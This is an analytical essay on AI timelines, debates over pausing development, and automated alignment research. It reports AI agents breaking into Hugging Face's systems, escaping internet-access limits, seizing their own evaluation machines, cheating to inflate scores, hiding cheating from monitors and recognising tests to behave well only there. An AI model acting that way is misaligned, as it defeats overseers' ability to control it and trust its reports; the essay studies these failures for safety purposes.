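Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached a similar conclusion that month. Speaking for himself in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed.

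In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody can stop them. His numbers are reasonably consistent, since one third times one half is about 17%, which is well above 10%. But he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports any of them, and that every such number is a subjective opinion.

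An OpenAI Foundation board member became more worried partly because of METR's report on Anthropic and partly because of progress in mathematics. He thinks AI contributed to more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way, though he accepts that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. Both differences should slow progress, since a computer can check a proof in minutes while a new training method may need weeks of expensive experiments.

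He wants to pause now, instead of waiting for clearer danger, because of security. If a company builds a very powerful model and holds it back, somebody may steal it, and going slowly becomes too risky. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. This sets an earlier deadline, since the security has to be ready before the model is.

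Christiano also thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together could do better. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But the current approaches would probably fail for related reasons, and a company would also need to know which one had worked.

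Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder request in September. In an essay quoted by ETV Bharat, he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures can catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. METR was already studying Anthropic when the essay appeared.

If a slowdown added a year or two, a SAR due in mid-2027 would arrive in mid-2028 or mid-2029. Whether that is enough depends on how people use the time. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, includes a list of possible uses:

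- learning to read a model's internal workings
- building up independent auditors and giving them practice
- developing stronger controls on what AI systems can do
- investigating individual cases of misbehaviour in depth.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that researchers are already doing useful alignment work on existing models. It therefore rejects the argument, which some people used to make, that alignment researchers needed more advanced models to study before they could make progress.

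### Later dates and the case against pausing

The case for a deadline doesn't depend on a SAR being likely in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half, yet writes on his blog, thezvi, that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if a company builds it that year. He also wants plans that still work if nothing dramatic happens until later. In *AI #194* he warns against treating the 2027 forecasts as guarantees, since half of all events should happen after the median date a well-calibrated forecaster gives. An uneventful 2027 would be evidence against the forecasters, but it wouldn't refute someone who had given the event a 40% chance.

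Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly disagree about whether AI can drive its own progress for long on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both think the situation is strange enough to need a plan, and that hostility towards China makes a treaty harder to reach.

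They also disagree about how advanced AI would treat people, which may matter more than when it arrives. Suppose rapid self-improvement has a 15% chance under Erdil's view and a 50% chance under Kokotajlo's. If it leads to loss of control half the time, the overall risks are 7.5% and 25%, and either would justify drastic action. If it does so one time in twenty, the risks fall to about 0.8% and 2.5%. In this example, changing the assumption about how AI is likely to behave changes the risk tenfold, while the disagreement about timing changes it about threefold.

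Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, opposes a pause by only the leading companies. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. He argues that safety measures take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare, and that trailing companies would catch up during a pause. Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

His point about trailing companies implies that a pause by the leader delays the first SAR by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. If a company four months ahead stopped for a year, a rival would build the first SAR only four months later than the leader would have. This is not an argument against the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now, and he thinks the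 agreement of fewer than ten people might be enough.

Scott Alexander accepts that a global pause would be best but doubts it will happen. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that if careful companies stop and careful employees resign, the race will continue without the people most likely to make it safer. Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations with public warnings do get results. The disagreement depends partly on how likely a global pause is, since Alexander's concern matters most if there isn't one.

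Others fear that AI development would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' momentum, which a pause would probably end, leaving only slow improvements in hardware. On this view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a technology this valuable would not stay abandoned for long, and that stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little.

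Grace's answer seems better supported. Even if computation and algorithms improved much more slowly, a decade could still bring roughly as much progress as three years do now. A collapse in investment could slow growth further, but that would delay superintelligence by decades at most unless every later generation also chose not to resume investing. The strongest part of wolajacy's case is that people who died during the delay would lose whatever superintelligence might have done for them.

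### Alignment as a source of delay

Alignment problems can also delay the forecast date. Cotra suspected in 2020 that testing and regulation might delay the first transformative models. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He expects longer timelines if companies or governments limit the pace.

OpenAI held back its systems several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press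 Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions affect a forecast differently. Shelving a release delays public access to a model, but a SAR can exist without being released. Pausing training delays the next model, though if time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause sets progress back by only about a ninth of a doubling. The September pause could matter more because it covered so much of OpenAI's work. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Even so, a pause at OpenAI alone barely affects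 the forecast of a SAR in 2027, because that forecast is about whichever company builds one first.

Unreliable AI can slow research even if nobody orders a pause. If an agent does ten hours of a researcher's work but the researcher needs five hours to check it, the gain is only twofold. An AI company has a strong commercial reason to fix this unreliability, but less reason to look for misbehaviour that leaves the results looking good. In their debate for Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment would slow AI's improvement of itself.

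To include a possible slowdown, a forecaster needs two conditional forecasts and the chance of a slowdown:

overall chance = chance of no slowdown × forecast without one + chance of slowdown × forecast with one

For example, AGI might have a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall chance of AGI by 2028 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. The next table keeps the 50% fixed and varies the 20% and the 40%.

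| Chance of a slowdown | 10% by 2028 if it happens | 20% by 2028 if it happens | 35% by 2028 if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| 40% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 26% | 32% | 41% |

A possible slowdown also makes the median date later. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 65% without a slowdown and 35% with one. The overall chance is then 53%, so the median moves from the end of 2028 to around the middle of 2030. A forecast that ignores a possible slowdown would be about a year and a half too early, even if all its technical assumptions were right.

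The forecast can also change the chance of a slowdown. If a prediction of a SAR in 2027 persuades governments to slow development, the SAR may arrive later than predicted. Critics could then cite the missed date as a failure, and supporters could blame the slowdown even if the forecast would have been wrong without it. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by publishing separate forecasts with and without a slowdown and stating in advance what would count as one.

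### Alignment research done by AI

Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself. The same acceleration that leaves less time for alignment research would then also speed up that research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as they have begun to speed up the rest of AI development. In that project's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

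A broader test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, exploiting a score, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents worked on one kind at a time, and the models they trained were small, with about two to seven billion parameters.

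Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

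gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that works on some benchmarks but not others. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

To block some obvious shortcuts, the rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden for each kind of misbehaviour. As a final test, they used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

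The leading method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Results on Petri also improved in almost every case. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Varied benchmarks were essential because training against only one did not produce a general improvement.

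Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training chip, and the researchers earned $150.

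This comparison favours the agents. People had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test it and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals. The study shows that agents can search many plausible methods cheaply, which would be valuable even if people had better ideas on average.

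In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used Petri to choose among its attempts, and so did the comparison with the released model, so the result may partly reflect fitting the training to the test.

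The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If AI development produced several years of progress in a few months, AI systems would have to either align successors with a much larger lead in ability or align many successors in small steps without passing on a serious mistake.

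Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents retested an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model could recognise in its own work. Anthropic thinks the monitoring caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but future models might not.

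The main limit, reflected in the title's word "well-characterized", is that the agents could improve only what a benchmark already measured, while the most dangerous failures may be rare or new. Some may appear only after a model has worked for several days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. thezvi also mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

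Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how a plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard for people to check. AI could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The company would then wrongly believe it had aligned the next model. They consider this separately from the case where the AI finds no solution and the company at least knows the problem remains.

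Whether alignment research meets the deadline depends on how much AI speeds it up relative to other AI development. Suppose a SAR is four years away at the old pace and alignment needs five years of work. If AI doubles both speeds, the SAR arrives in two years and alignment is ready after two and a half, still six months late. If AI triples the speed of alignment research but only doubles the speed of other AI development, alignment is ready after 20 months, four months before the SAR. Chen and colleagues' results make a large speed-up believable for problems with good benchmarks. Nobody has shown the same for the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

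### Human aims from human text

The route to AGI affects how hard alignment will be. On the scaling route, pretraining text contains many human judgements about what is kind, fair or dishonest. Models learn to predict these judgements and can usually explain them well. But a model can predict what an honest person would write without being honest itself, so learning these judgements may not lead it to share human aims, as some people hope it will.

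Chen and colleagues' study gives some support to the optimistic view. About 74% of the agents' methods used answers written by the model the agents were trying to improve, and none copied a stronger model. The model could evidently already produce the better behaviour, so training only had to make it more common.

Later reinforcement learning may change what a model has learned from people. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano and Wiblin). When developers punish cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. These problems matter more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute.

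The effect of correcting a model can also depend on what the model was like beforehand. In 2025 Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change, reduces sycophancy and makes the model harder to trick into harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues report that Africa and Mani found in 2026 that the same kind of training can entrench existing misalignment.

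Irving doubts that good behaviour will spread to new situations by itself. He also points out in his interview with Reed that mistakes in alignment are harder to learn from than mistakes in building capable AI. When developers fail to make a model more capable, they get a weak model and try again, but a serious alignment failure may leave them no second attempt.

The main reply is that current models mostly behave well and that correcting them has taken little effort. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well today's good behaviour predicts the behaviour of much more powerful systems. Sonnet 5's improvement from 2,400 examples is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test would bear directly on the disagreement, and a company could run it on existing models.

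### Scores and simulated tests

In virtual environments, models sometimes learn to raise their scores without doing the task. The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. The agents also took control of the computers running their own evaluation, according to Christiano and Wiblin.

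Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same sequence of events as an attempted takeover, although the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize lasting control. Mowshowitz suggests some milder outcomes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. An AI might stop once it had its reward, decide that the consequences were too risky, or give itself away while people could still intervene. The incident is good evidence that agents will go well outside their task to get a score, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with more power.

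Developers also test models in simulated situations, but these tests become less useful if a model recognises them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests and underestimate the real rate by a factor of five. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model telling testers that it thought it was being tested. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested, because such a method could improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

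Better environments can fix some of this. Christiano expects fixing scoring programs and improving graders to help for the next few generations of models. Developers can also compare simulated tests with records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. These fixes work best while people can still understand what the agents are doing. Teams of agents may make that harder. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

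A forecaster who expects rapid progress from reinforcement learning should also give more weight to delay, because the training that raises an agent's scores fastest seems to produce the behaviour that made OpenAI stop training runs.

### Copying what people do

Recordings from augmented reality glasses avoid part of this problem, because a model that imitates people has no score to exploit. But a recording shows what somebody did and may not show why. An electrician who skips a safety check may have done it earlier, judged it unnecessary, or felt pressure from a manager to finish. The video looks the same in each case, but a model that copies the action could be right in the first and dangerous in the third.

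More footage does not show a robot what people want if they regularly act against their own wishes. A robot trained on a million hours of hurried work would learn to hurry. The factory workers who wear cameras while they sew are also following their employer's instructions, so the recordings are weak evidence of what they would choose. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of first-person video tested whether a robot could tell when a person would want it to stop.

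The best reply is that wearers could correct the model. Someone who rejects a suggestion and explains why gives information about their aims that silent video lacks. But if developers train the model to win the wearer's approval, it may learn to agree with people instead of helping them. Sycophancy was one of the harder problems for Chen and colleagues' agents. When they tested which parts of their system mattered, the complete version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy, far less than the 85% that Anthropic reports for deception. Wearers would also often approve of bad advice before its effects appeared, such as advice to make a repair that looks sound but fails a year later.
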